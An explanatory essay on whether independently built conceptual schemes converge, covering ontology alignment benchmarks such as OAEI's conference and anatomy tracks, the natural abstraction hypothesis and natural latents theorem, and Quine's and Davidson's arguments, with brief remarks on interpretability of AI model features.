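# Whether independently built conceptual schemes converge, and what this means for concepts shared by AI and humans

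## What is a conceptual scheme, and how can two of them be compared?

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories and relations that someone, or something, uses to divide up a domain. A cook and a botanist, for example, have different schemes for plants, so the cook classes the tomato as a vegetable and the botanist classes it as a fruit. Philosophers and anthropologists have long asked whether people who start out separately end up with the same scheme. Computer scientists have produced an unusual body of evidence on this question, mostly as a by-product of other work. For decades they have written conceptual schemes in formal logic so that software can use them. They call these written schemes ontologies, and different teams have often written them for the same subject. Two hospitals whose databases use different ontologies cannot pool their records until someone works out which categories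 correspond. People have now attempted this kind of matching many times and counted how often it worked.

Convergence here means that separate builders or learners arrive at concepts that translate into each other with little loss. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence too, because a trained model sorts its inputs by categories that nobody designed, and anyone checking what the model does has to describe those categories in human words.

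### Two ontologies of one domain

In 2005 researchers at the University of Economics in Prague began collecting ontologies of academic conference organisation. Their collection, OntoFarm, grew to 16 ontologies and became a standard test for programs that match ontologies automatically. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) runs a contest for these programs and is 20 years old, according to *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025).

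Two of the 16, cmt and ekaw, will serve as the example. The designers of cmt worked from a piece of conference-management software, and those of ekaw from their own experience of running a conference. OAEI's *Conference track* (2023) lists 36 classes for cmt and 74 for ekaw. Thiéblin, Haemmerlé and Trojahn took a small fragment from each in *Automatic evaluation of complex alignments*.

The ekaw fragment has the classes Document, Paper, Review, Person, Accepted_Paper and Rejected_Paper. A class is a category, and the individual things in it, such as a particular paper or reviewer, are its instances. Subclass statements arrange the classes in a hierarchy, in which every Accepted_Paper is a Paper and every Paper is a Document. Logicians write the first of these statements as Accepted_Paper ⊑ Paper. A property is a relation between things. The fragment's only property, authorOf, links a person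 to what they wrote.

The cmt fragment also has the classes Document, Paper, Review and Person. It has a class Decision, with the subclasses Acceptance and Rejection, and a property hasDecision that links a paper to its decision, but no class of accepted papers.

Designers can also declare two classes disjoint, which means that nothing belongs to both. Accepted_Paper and Rejected_Paper would be natural candidates, as would Person and Document. Without such declarations, almost nothing in an ontology can contradict anything else.

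An ontology differs slightly from the scheme in its designer's head. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, calls that scheme a conceptualization and defines it as a triple ⟨D, W, R⟩, where D is the things in the domain, W the possible states of affairs, and R a set of conceptual relations. Each relation is a function that picks out, for every possible state, the things it holds of. For blocks on a table, the concept "above" is the rule that gives the right list of which block sits over which in any arrangement, not just the current one. An ontology's axioms only approximate such rules, excluding some unintended readings but allowing others.

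An English ontology and an Italian one can therefore express the same conceptualization. More awkwardly, two systems can use the same vocabulary, and even have compatible axioms, although their designers meant things that do not overlap.

### Correspondences, alignments and scores

A correspondence is a statement that relates an element of one ontology to an element of another. Equivalence is the usual relation, but one class may also be broader or narrower than the other, or merely overlap with it. *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching* (2023) gives the common formal version, which adds a confidence between 0 and 1. In the conference example, the simplest correspondence is

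⟨ekaw:Paper, cmt:Paper, ≡, 1⟩

that is, the two Paper classes are equivalent, with full confidence. For accepted papers this form fails, since cmt has no such class. Thiéblin, Haemmerlé and Trojahn build the missing class out of cmt's parts:

⟨ekaw:Accepted_Paper, ∃cmt:hasDecision.cmt:Acceptance, ≡, 1⟩

The second member is "whatever has at least one decision of the type Acceptance". Specialists call this a complex correspondence, and the one for Paper a simple correspondence. Anyone who measures convergence by counting only simple correspondences will report that Accepted_Paper has no counterpart in cmt, although it can be translated into cmt's terms.

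An alignment is a set of correspondences between two ontologies. (In AI safety, the word instead refers to the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) Organisers score a program by comparing its alignment with a reference alignment made by people. If a program proposes eight correspondences and six of them are among the reference's ten, it has six hits, two false alarms and four misses.

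- Precision, the share of its proposals that are right, is 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of the right ones that it found, is 6/10 = 0.60.
- F-measure, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

Because the F-measure is a harmonic mean, it is low when either precision or recall is low. If there are ten correspondences to find, a program that proposes only one, correctly, gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F-measure is only 0.18. A test that covers many pairs of ontologies also needs a way to average the scores. In the conference test, according to OAEI's *Details for the crisp reference alignment evaluation for the Conference track* (2025), the organisers add up hits, false alarms and misses over all 21 pairs before calculating precision and recall, so pairs with many correspondences affect the result more.

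These scores measure how well a program reproduces human judgement, not how similar two ontologies are. If two ontologies of a hundred classes each have only three in common, a program that finds exactly those three gets a perfect F-measure. Assessing convergence also requires knowing how much of each ontology has a counterpart in the other.

The human judgements behind a reference alignment are less settled than the word "reference" suggests. Thiéblin, Cheatham and colleagues (2020), in *A consensual dataset for complex ontology matching evaluation*, report that the first conference reference alignments were based on the majority opinion of three evaluators, followed by discussion at a workshop. Cheatham and Hitzler, in *Conference v2.0*, later took 168 correspondences from the reference that conflicted with the output of at least one good matching program, and asked 13 experts whether the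 two labels in each meant the same thing. A majority said yes to 106. The experts split seven to six on 40 and were unanimous on only nine, though the reference alignment had listed all 168 with full confidence. Because these were disputed cases, the figures understate how much people agree overall, but they show that people disagree about some of what counts as a program's error.

### What two schemes can agree on

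"Do these schemes agree?" has at least four separate answers.

One concerns grouping, or which things go together. Both cmt and ekaw group accepted papers the same way, so if they described the same conference, asking either one for the accepted papers would return the same list.

Two schemes can also differ in where they draw boundaries. If a committee accepts a paper on condition that its authors revise it, one set of organisers might count it as accepted straight away and another only once the revision arrives, even though they would agree about nearly every paper. Schemes can differ in granularity too, or how finely they divide their domain. Translation between such schemes loses information only when it goes from the finer one to the coarser one. For example, a scheme with one class for all papers can absorb data from a scheme that separates long papers from short ones, but nobody can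 recover the distinction from the translated data.

Two schemes can group things identically and still differ in how their categories are related. In ekaw, an accepted paper is a kind of paper, while in cmt, acceptance is a kind of decision to which a paper is related. Guarino gives a purer example in a footnote. "Triangle" and "trilateral" pick out the same figures in every possible world, so an account in terms of possible worlds cannot distinguish them, though one concept is about angles and the other about sides. Complete agreement on grouping can thus leave the relations between concepts unsettled. The structure also has practical effects. Because cmt treats the decision as a thing in its own right, a designer could attach a date or a reason to it, whereas the ekaw fragment has no decision to attach them to.

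Finally, schemes may differ in their most general categories, which are the only ones a top-level ontology covers. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *Top-Level Ontologies*, explains the main division in one such ontology, the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO). Continuants, such as a person or a country, persist through time. Occurrents, such as a life or the opening of a flower, have parts that are stretches of time. Infancy, for example, is part of a person's life but not part of the person. Nothing can be both a continuant and an occurrent. An Acceptance could be the committee's act, which is an occurrent, or the lasting verdict in the files, which is a continuant. The cmt fragment doesn't specify which, so two designers could agree about every paper and still classify Acceptance differently.

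Disjointness statements make such disagreements detectable. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) gives the example of Plan, a class from an ontology about the origins of data. If an alignment places Plan under both continuant and occurrent, which are disjoint, the class can have no instances, and a reasoning program will detect this. Most of the incoherence in a set of large biomedical alignments came from clashes with disjointness statements, according to *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013).

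A single pair of ontologies can agree at one level and differ at another. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) reports a machine-checked alignment between IES and HQDM, two top-level ontologies for defence data. Five pairs of classes proved fully equivalent, including Element in IES and spatio_temporal_extent in HQDM. Entity in IES and individual in HQDM are not equivalent, because HQDM counts activities as individuals while IES does not count events as entities. Treating the two classes as equivalent would force Arrest and more than a hundred other IES classes to be entities. Entity is instead a narrower class than individual.

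### How separate were the builders?

Agreement between two builders is more interesting the more independently they worked, and independence comes in degrees. The OntoFarm designers had no common guidelines and did not discuss their ontologies with one another, but all 16 ontologies are in English and their designers came from the same academic world. When Svab and Svatek invited colleagues to contribute, they recommended the domain precisely because "all of us are 'domain experts'". Many of the designers also modelled their ontologies on conference software, and these software packages do similar jobs for similar customers.

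Shared language is the mildest of these links and the hardest to avoid. Cheatham and Hitzler found that the 141 correspondences on which all the matching programs agreed were simple string matches, meaning that the two designers had used the same word. Shared training is a stronger link, since two anatomists who learned from the same textbook will reproduce its chapter divisions. Builders may also copy terms from an older ontology. The link is strongest when a committee deliberately harmonises two schemes, because their agreement afterwards is evidence of what the committee decided.

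Agreement between two conceptual schemes tells us little about the world if a common cause would have produced it anyway. Suppose two builders would both arrive at a certain category nine times in ten if the world imposes it, but might do so only one time in ten if it does not and they work in isolation. Their agreement then favours the hypothesis that the world imposes the category by nine to one. If they shared a textbook, so that they would agree eight times in ten even if the world did not impose the category, the same agreement would favour that hypothesis by only nine to eight. The numbers are invented, but the evidence weakens in the same way whenever a shared source makes agreement likely under both hypotheses.

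It does not follow that such agreement is worthless. The textbook's author may have been tracking something real, in which case there is one witness where there seemed to be two. And disagreement becomes more telling as the links grow stronger. The designers of cmt and ekaw had a language, a profession and a subject in common, and they still handled acceptance differently, so the subject evidently did not dictate the treatment. (Some caution applies even here: OntoFarm's project page admits that most of the ontologies contain modelling errors, and a slip is not a rival concept.)

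### Concepts that nobody wrote down

A trained neural network contains no list of classes and represents a picture or a sentence as a pattern of activity across its internal units. This pattern is in effect a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, called an embedding. Distances between points indicate which inputs the model treats as alike. If two models both place cats near dogs and far from lorries, they group these things in the same way, even if no coordinate in one matches any coordinate in the other. A feature is a direction in this space, or a single unit, that responds to one recognisable property, such as a text being in French. It is the nearest thing a model has to a class, but it has no name or definition, so a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it and gives it a label.

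Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, depends on those labels being good translations. If a feature corresponds to what people mean by deception, a person can watch it and know when to worry. If it matches the human concept on every example the researcher tried but differs on others, the label will mislead people in the unfamiliar cases where they most need it. The problem of common causes also applies here, because a language model learns from text that people wrote and may have inherited its categories from them. Inherited concepts are good enough for monitoring a model, but they are much weaker support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learners settle on the same concepts because of how the world is organised.

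## Why expect separate builders to arrive at the same concepts, and why doubt it?

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He started from the observation that people care about trees, cars and other people, not about the states of particles. Anyone who wants a machine to pursue human ends therefore needs a way to translate between its concepts and ours. Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims:

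- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains everything about it that matters far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

A gear illustrates abstractability. It contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but an engineer needs only the angle through which it has turned to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth attributes this loss of detail mainly to chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, even the slightest uncertainty about their starting positions grows until nobody can say where any of them is. Only quantities that never change stay predictable, such as the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Physicists use these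 same quantities to describe a gas.

Any of the claims could fail while the others held. The world might permit small summaries that most learners never find, or learners might all find the same summaries while people use different ones. An early test used a random artificial network, in which each variable depends on some of the others plus noise. The information linking two distant regions, each containing 110 variables, had only about three to ten dimensions, according to a summary in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. This supports abstractability but is almost no evidence for human-compatibility, because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

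In the same discussion, Wentworth added an idea that much of the later argument depends on. He expects the set of natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but there is no almost identical natural concept for anyone to hold instead. What people care about affects which concepts they pick from the set, but not which concepts are in it. This would help explain how one person can learn what another means by a word from a few examples.

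One reader doubted that separate builders would arrive at the same concepts, and compared concepts to the palette of 100 colours that best reproduces a picture. A small change in the picture shifts the best palette slightly, so concepts might shift by degrees too. The reply was that slight differences are harmless. Different clustering programs draw slightly different boundaries around the same data, but they find six clusters, or three, or two, and never a continuous range of groupings.

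### Natural latents

Wentworth hoped for theorems about which learners find which abstractions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a narrower result, that under a certain condition one learner's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's.

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the learner's model that the learner never observes directly. Two properties of such a variable matter here.

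- Mediation: the parts are independent once the variable Λ is known, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to work out the variable, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and two chunks that are far apart have nothing else in common. An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives the intuition behind the theorem, which is that a mediator must include everything the parts share, even partially, while a redundant variable may include only what they share fully.

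The theorem states that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. When the variables are discrete and the conditions hold exactly, the proof takes a few lines. Fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, the two parts are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are both equal to Λ′. For any value v, therefore,

P(Λ′ = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(Λ′ = v | λ)²

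Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given λ, one value of Λ′ has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Λ′ is therefore a function of Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob chooses that accounts for the dependence between the parts. If Bob's is natural too, each determines the other. Among latents that mediate, translation is guaranteed only for natural ones. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, or the whole of X₂, since either makes the parts independent. Alice can be sure of a translation from both only if her latent can be worked out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

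### Two runs of a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias Λ, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times (X₁), and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Λ′ is the side that came up more often in the first run.

Mediation holds exactly, because the first run gives no further information about the second to someone who knows the bias. Redundancy holds only approximately, because the two runs nearly always have the same majority but may not if the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Someone who has seen only the second run has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. A rough check gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority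 is in much doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit.

Errors of this kind add up. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a short alternative proof of the theorem, and in that language the bound is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. The first term on the right is the failure of mediation, and the other two are the failures of redundancy. For the coin they are 0, 0 and 0.058, so the bias fixes the majority to within 0.058 bits. (Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives 0.12.)

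The majority side is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the runs. Even if we know the coin lands mostly heads, the first run tells us more about the second: if the first has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too. The bias comes close to having both properties, since each run gives nearly the same estimate of it. If Alice thinks of the coin in terms of long-run frequencies and Bob in terms of lopsided weight, her concept will be approximately a function of his, even if they have never communicated.

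### What the theorem leaves open

Many things that vary together have no natural latent. A father's height and his son's are correlated, but no fact about both can be determined with certainty from either one alone. An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity is the same in both things and accounts for all of the dependence between them.

The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it should suit a learner with limited capacity, and it is the largest redundant variable, so it should suit one that cannot rely on any single input. Translation could still be hard. Bob's latent could be an encrypted version of Alice's, and the function connecting them would exist even if nobody could find it. It is also an open question whether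 a strict natural latent exists whenever there is a looser kind, which has some randomness of its own. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that it does, but they withdrew the proof in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* because of a "fatal flaw".

The most demanding premise is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They must assign the same probability to every combination of observations and agree on how to split the observations into parts. Two real learners will rarely match exactly, so it matters what happens when they only come close.

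*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample. A message of a million random bits goes into a communication line. Alice is almost certain that the line copies it perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much probability distributions differ. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty, and each satisfies the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. Predictions that are close by this measure therefore need not produce similar natural latents.

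People disagree about how much this matters in practice. One reader of the post pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so perhaps concepts should be sensitive to small amounts of evidence. Alice and Bob's disagreement would also be brief if they watched the line together, because 50 bits arriving intact would bring Bob to even odds. The authors also found a partial fix. For latents built by redrawing each part at random given the others, they proved a bound on how far apart two learners with similar predictions can be, though it weakens as the number of parts grows. Still, the counterexample shows that two learners can nearly agree about what will happen without nearly agreeing about concepts.

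### Rabbits and rabbit stages

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a doubt that would remain even if the predictions matched perfectly. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might equally mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but only after translating the local word for "same", and a different translation of that word can make either alternative fit the answers. Quine concluded that several translations fit everything the speakers do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

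The natural latents theorem guarantees that two learners share information, but not that they divide the world into the same kinds of things. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so each of these variables determines the others, and they are equivalent under the theorem. "Triangle" and "trilateral" raise the same difficulty in Guarino's account.

For many purposes the difference is harmless. Someone who wants to know when a machine has detected a rabbit loses nothing if its internal variable really tracks rabbit stages. But the difference matters when writing a top-level ontology such as BFO, which requires a decision about whether a rabbit persists through time or has stretches of time as parts. Wentworth and Lorell support their view by pointing out that language works at all, and that babies learn words from very few examples. This is good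 evidence that people narrow down the candidate meanings in the same way before they hear the word. But it doesn't refute Quine's claim, since all his translations of "gavagai" would work equally well for hunting rabbits.

### Categories that depend on purposes

A more practical objection is that learners form the categories their goals require. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues this with a game in which a player can turn each pixel on a six-by-six board black or white. One system scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. An otherwise identical system scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the inner four-by-four square. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will develop categories for the top and bottom halves, and the second will develop categories for the rim and the centre. A system with unlimited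 memory might form no categories and instead store the right move for every pixel.

The essay also considers systems with different senses and surroundings. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. Defenders of the hypothesis can exclude such cases by requiring similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. But with all four requirements, the essay argues, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

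A defender who replied under the essay conceded only one of the four points, that learners must face mostly the same environment. The defender argued that they don't need the same senses, since people cannot see infrared or radio waves but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Nor do they need the same goals or constraints, and a failure to converge across different goals is "one of the most canonical things" that would refute the hypothesis. The defender limited these claims to learners with broad, general abilities, since a narrow learner may need only a few of the natural abstractions. A general learner could in principle do without them, for example by simulating everything at the level of particles, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data.

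The reply makes the hypothesis clearer but harder to test, since a defender can always say that a learner that failed to converge was too narrow. The pixel game is also limited as evidence. If the starting colours are random, no pixel carries information about any other, and only the scoring rule connects them, so the game has no structure for learners to converge on. It therefore shows that purposes can create categories where the world has none, but doesn't show that they override structure that already exists. Another reader noted that if both systems played on one board, each would have to predict the other's moves and would need the other's categories to do so.

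Human concepts provide better examples than pixels do. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by picturing a third island off to the side and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, even though it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding modern sailors' bird's-eye charts. The navigators and modern sailors cross the same ocean, but they use different concepts because they have different tools.

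The same commenter cited American land law, which once gave a landowner everything above the land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights over their land. Wentworth answered that the concept of land ownership had not changed. People are bad at defining their concepts in writing, and they repair the definitions when new cases turn up. If that is right, people whose written definitions conflict may still share the same concept.

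### Convergence that depends on shared pressures

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which appeared in 2026, takes a position between these two. It borrows the idea of convergent evolution from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but are built very differently because they have no backbone. The similar shape therefore depended on the backbone the other animals already shared, as well as on the need to swim efficiently.

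On this view, concepts converge when learners have similar data, similar limits and similar tasks. Some pressures toward the same concepts are nearly universal. Any learner with finite memory gains by treating an apple as one object with a position and a speed instead of tracking some 10²⁵ separate quantities, so even aliens would probably have a concept of solid objects. Aliens would be likely to have concepts such as money or promises only if they had studied human beings.

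Image classifiers show how agreement can depend on the learner. A network trained on photographs recognises apples about as people do, but a carefully chosen, barely visible change to the pixels can make it label an apple a toaster. Researchers trained networks on several resolutions of each picture at once and required a consistent answer. These networks were much harder to fool, and the changes that still worked made sense to people. For example, a picture of an elephant had to be altered to show green skin and spikes before the network classified it as a dinosaur. The photographs contained enough information for a more human-like concept, but the ordinary networks had not learned it.

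The convergent abstraction hypothesis is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, so most evidence for natural abstractions supports it equally well. That includes the similarities between separately trained networks that gave rise to the Platonic representation hypothesis, since those networks have much in common. One critic objected that the two ideas describe a single phenomenon, just as wings evolved repeatedly only because the physics of flight is the same everywhere. The cause is the same, but the hypotheses differ on what happens when the learner changes. Any sufficiently general learner should keep an abstraction that is natural in Wentworth's sense, even with a new design or goal. Learners that share a merely convergent abstraction may agree on every ordinary case but disagree under a different design or strong pressure.

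### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

All these doubts assume that conceptual schemes can differ, perhaps completely. Davidson (1973) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of a completely different scheme makes no sense.

Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another, so a wholly different scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. Philosophers usually say that what makes something a language or a scheme is that it organises the world or fits experience, and Davidson rejects both answers. Organising requires several things to arrange. Someone can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself as a single undivided thing. If the alien scheme arranges objects that we can also pick out, we share a good deal with its users and can begin to translate.

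For Davidson, saying that a scheme fits all possible experience adds nothing to saying that it is true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. He doubts that we can understand truth apart from translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he holds that an account of truth for a language must yield, for each of its sentences, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p is a translation of s into our own language. We could not write any such statement for a language we could not translate.

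Davidson then turns to partial failure. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend with good eyesight admires the "handsome yawl". The two boats differ in the position of the smaller mast. The friend may be wrong about the boat or may use the word differently, and we choose whichever reading makes better sense of everything else the friend believes. Davidson thinks interpreters always work this way. They have to assume that speakers are right about most things before they can identify any particular disagreement, a policy known as the principle of charity. This means that no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

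Davidson's argument supports convergence less than it may seem to. He explicitly refuses to conclude that all speakers share one scheme, because if calling schemes different makes no sense, neither does calling them the same. He also accepts that one language may have a simple word whose range no word in another language matches, and that we can recognise this mismatch as long as most of the surrounding translation succeeds. The conference ontologies cmt and ekaw show such a mismatch. cmt has no class for accepted papers, which is easy to identify because both ontologies have papers, people and reviews. Some philosophers also object that Davidson refuted only one notion of a scheme, the one he found in Quine, and that people can understand another scheme's categories without being willing to use them.

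Concepts are especially hard to separate from beliefs in ontologies. Suppose one conference ontology states that every paper has at least three reviews and another does not. The statement could be part of what its designer means by "paper", or it could be a belief about how conferences work, and the axiom would be written the same way in either case. Charity also affects how people measure agreement. Evaluators who write a reference alignment assume that both designers were describing the same sort of event and knew what they were doing. They could not begin without that assumption, but it inclines them towards finding matches. Quine made a similar point about translation in a passage that Davidson quotes, saying that we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own".

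Davidson's argument is about speakers. An interpreter can compare a speaker's sentences with the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true, but a category inside a neural network is not a sentence that anyone holds true. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a model that produces perfectly translatable English but has some internal categories with no good translation.

### What each view predicts about ontologies

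The theorem on natural latents does not apply directly to ontologies, which contain definitions and no probabilities, but the wider dispute has consequences for them.

If natural abstractions form a discrete set, two designers may pick different categories, but both pick from that set. Where they describe the same part of a domain, their classes should coincide or one should subdivide the other, apart from small differences at the edges. Pairs of classes that overlap substantially, with neither containing the other, should be rare. The prediction is firmer for hearts and trees than for acceptance or justice, because human institutions and instincts partly determine what acceptance and justice are. Wentworth's remark about bad definitions could weaken any test, since an ontology consists of definitions, so a defender of the prediction can blame every mismatch on the wording. When definitions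 differ, a fairer test is whether the two designers would also sort the same examples differently.

If purposes shape categories, agreement between ontologies should depend more on their use than on their subject. Two ontologies written to run conference software should match each other better than either matches a historian of science's ontology of conferences. Differences should persist even in a subject as concrete as anatomy when users want different things, as a surgeon and a geneticist might.

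The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts that separate builders will agree well on ordinary cases but less well on unusual ones, such as a paper accepted on condition of revision. The hypothesis is difficult to test on ontologies because it counts a shared profession or textbook among the pressures that produce agreement. Only a comparison of builders who share a subject and little else could show how much agreement comes from the subject itself.

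If Quine is right, some pairs of ontologies will have several alignments that fit all the data equally well, particularly where the categories are most general. Experts would then disagree about which alignment is right, and no further fact would settle it. The seven-to-six votes in Cheatham and Hitzler's survey are consistent with this, although vague labels would produce the same result.

Davidson's argument implies that any two ontologies of the same domain will have something in common. This prediction is safe because anyone who found two with nothing in common would conclude that they described different domains. The overlap could still be nine tenths or one tenth, and we would have to count the shared concepts to find out.

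## How far do independently built ontologies match in benchmark tests?

Most of the available counts come from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which grew out of two events in 2004 and has held a contest every year since. The organisers provide pairs of ontologies, teams run their matching programs on them, and the organisers score the resulting alignments. In 2025 there were 20 programs and 12 test tracks, on subjects ranging from anatomy to comic books. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that the number of entrants has barely changed since 2012 and that the quality of the best alignments has plateaued. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) lists the next results as due on 30 September 2026 and no longer includes the English conference track.

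Benchmark tests are an indirect way to learn about concepts because the F-measure rates the matching programs, not the ontologies. To see how much the ontologies have in common, we need to compare the size of the reference alignment with the size of the ontologies. The programs' scores indicate how much of the agreement anyone could find just by comparing words.

### From labels to an alignment

About 50 programs entered the anatomy track between 2007 and 2016. Dragisic, Ivanova and colleagues reviewed their methods in *Experiences from the anatomy track in the ontology alignment evaluation initiative* (2017) and found that all of them compared labels. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two labels share by the number of distinct words across the two. The mouse ontology has an "internal thoracic artery" and the human one an "internal mammary artery". These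 labels share two of their four distinct words, so the pair scores 0.5.

A score of 0.5 can't show whether two names match, because "internal thoracic artery" and "internal thoracic vein", which are different vessels, would also score 0.5. Many programs therefore consult sources of background knowledge, such as a medical thesaurus, a dictionary or a web search engine. Uberon, an anatomy ontology that covers many animal species, links the two artery names to a single entry because they are synonyms.

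Most programs also use the structure of the ontologies, raising the score of a pair of classes when the classes around them match. The mouse class "intercostales internus" and the human class "Internal Intercostal Muscle" are fairly different strings, but their parent classes match, and so do their sibling classes for the external intercostal muscles.

A program then combines this evidence, usually as a weighted sum. Suppose labels have a weight of 0.5, structure 0.2 and background knowledge 0.3, and that the two arteries score 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Their total is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.71. An artery and a vein that score 0.5, 0.3 and 0 have a total of 0.31. With a threshold of 0.6, the program keeps the first pair and drops the second. The weights and most of the scores in this example are invented. Several programs then allow each class only one match. Some also merge the two ontologies and delete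 correspondences until no logical contradictions remain. A few recent programs pass their most doubtful pairs to a language model. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) examines this approach.

In practice, labels can matter more than anything else. The pharmacogenomics track consists of records that each link a drug, a genetic factor and an effect on the patient. These records have no names of their own. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues ran LogMap, a program that has entered the contest since 2011, on this track, and it matched no pairs of records. After they added labels, LogMap produced matches, and changing what the records were linked to then made no difference. Another program, Matcha, matched unlabelled records in small trials with two records at a time, but it ran out of memory on the real task.

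### Mouse and human anatomy

The anatomy track pairs the Adult Mouse Anatomy (2,744 classes) with the human anatomy section of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (3,304 classes). Matcha had the best F-measure in 2025, 0.941, the same as its 2024 score, according to OAEI (2025).

The reference alignment contains only 1,516 correspondences, so this result does not mean that the two ontologies are 94% alike. The 2025 scores are consistent with the count of 1,516. A simple baseline program that pairs only identical labels proposed 946 correspondences with a precision of 0.997, so about 943 were right. Its recall was 0.622, which implies a total of about 1,516 (943 / 0.622).

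If each class has at most one equivalent in the other ontology, 1,516 of the 2,744 mouse classes (55%) and 1,516 of the 3,304 human classes (46%) have a match. The two ontologies then contain 4,532 distinct concepts in total (2,744 + 3,304 − 1,516) and share about a third of them.

Few of the rest are rival concepts. The builders of the reference alignment compared the two ontologies and traced most of the differences to coverage, granularity and the design of the hierarchy. About a third of the mouse classes sit directly under the root, while the human classes are on average twice as deep in their hierarchy. So the two teams often picked out the same body parts but arranged them differently.

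About 62% of the shared concepts have the same label in both ontologies, apart from trivial differences such as capital letters. The other 570 or so have different labels. For example, "Optic chiasma" corresponds to "Optic Commissure", "cervical vertebra 2" to "Axis of the Vertebra", and "hindlimb skin" to "Skin of the Lower Limb and Hip". These matches are more interesting as evidence of convergence because the builders cannot have arrived at them by reusing a word, though they may still have learned the same comparative anatomy. The best program of 2025 found 82% of the correspondences between differently worded labels, compared with 83% for the best program of 2016.

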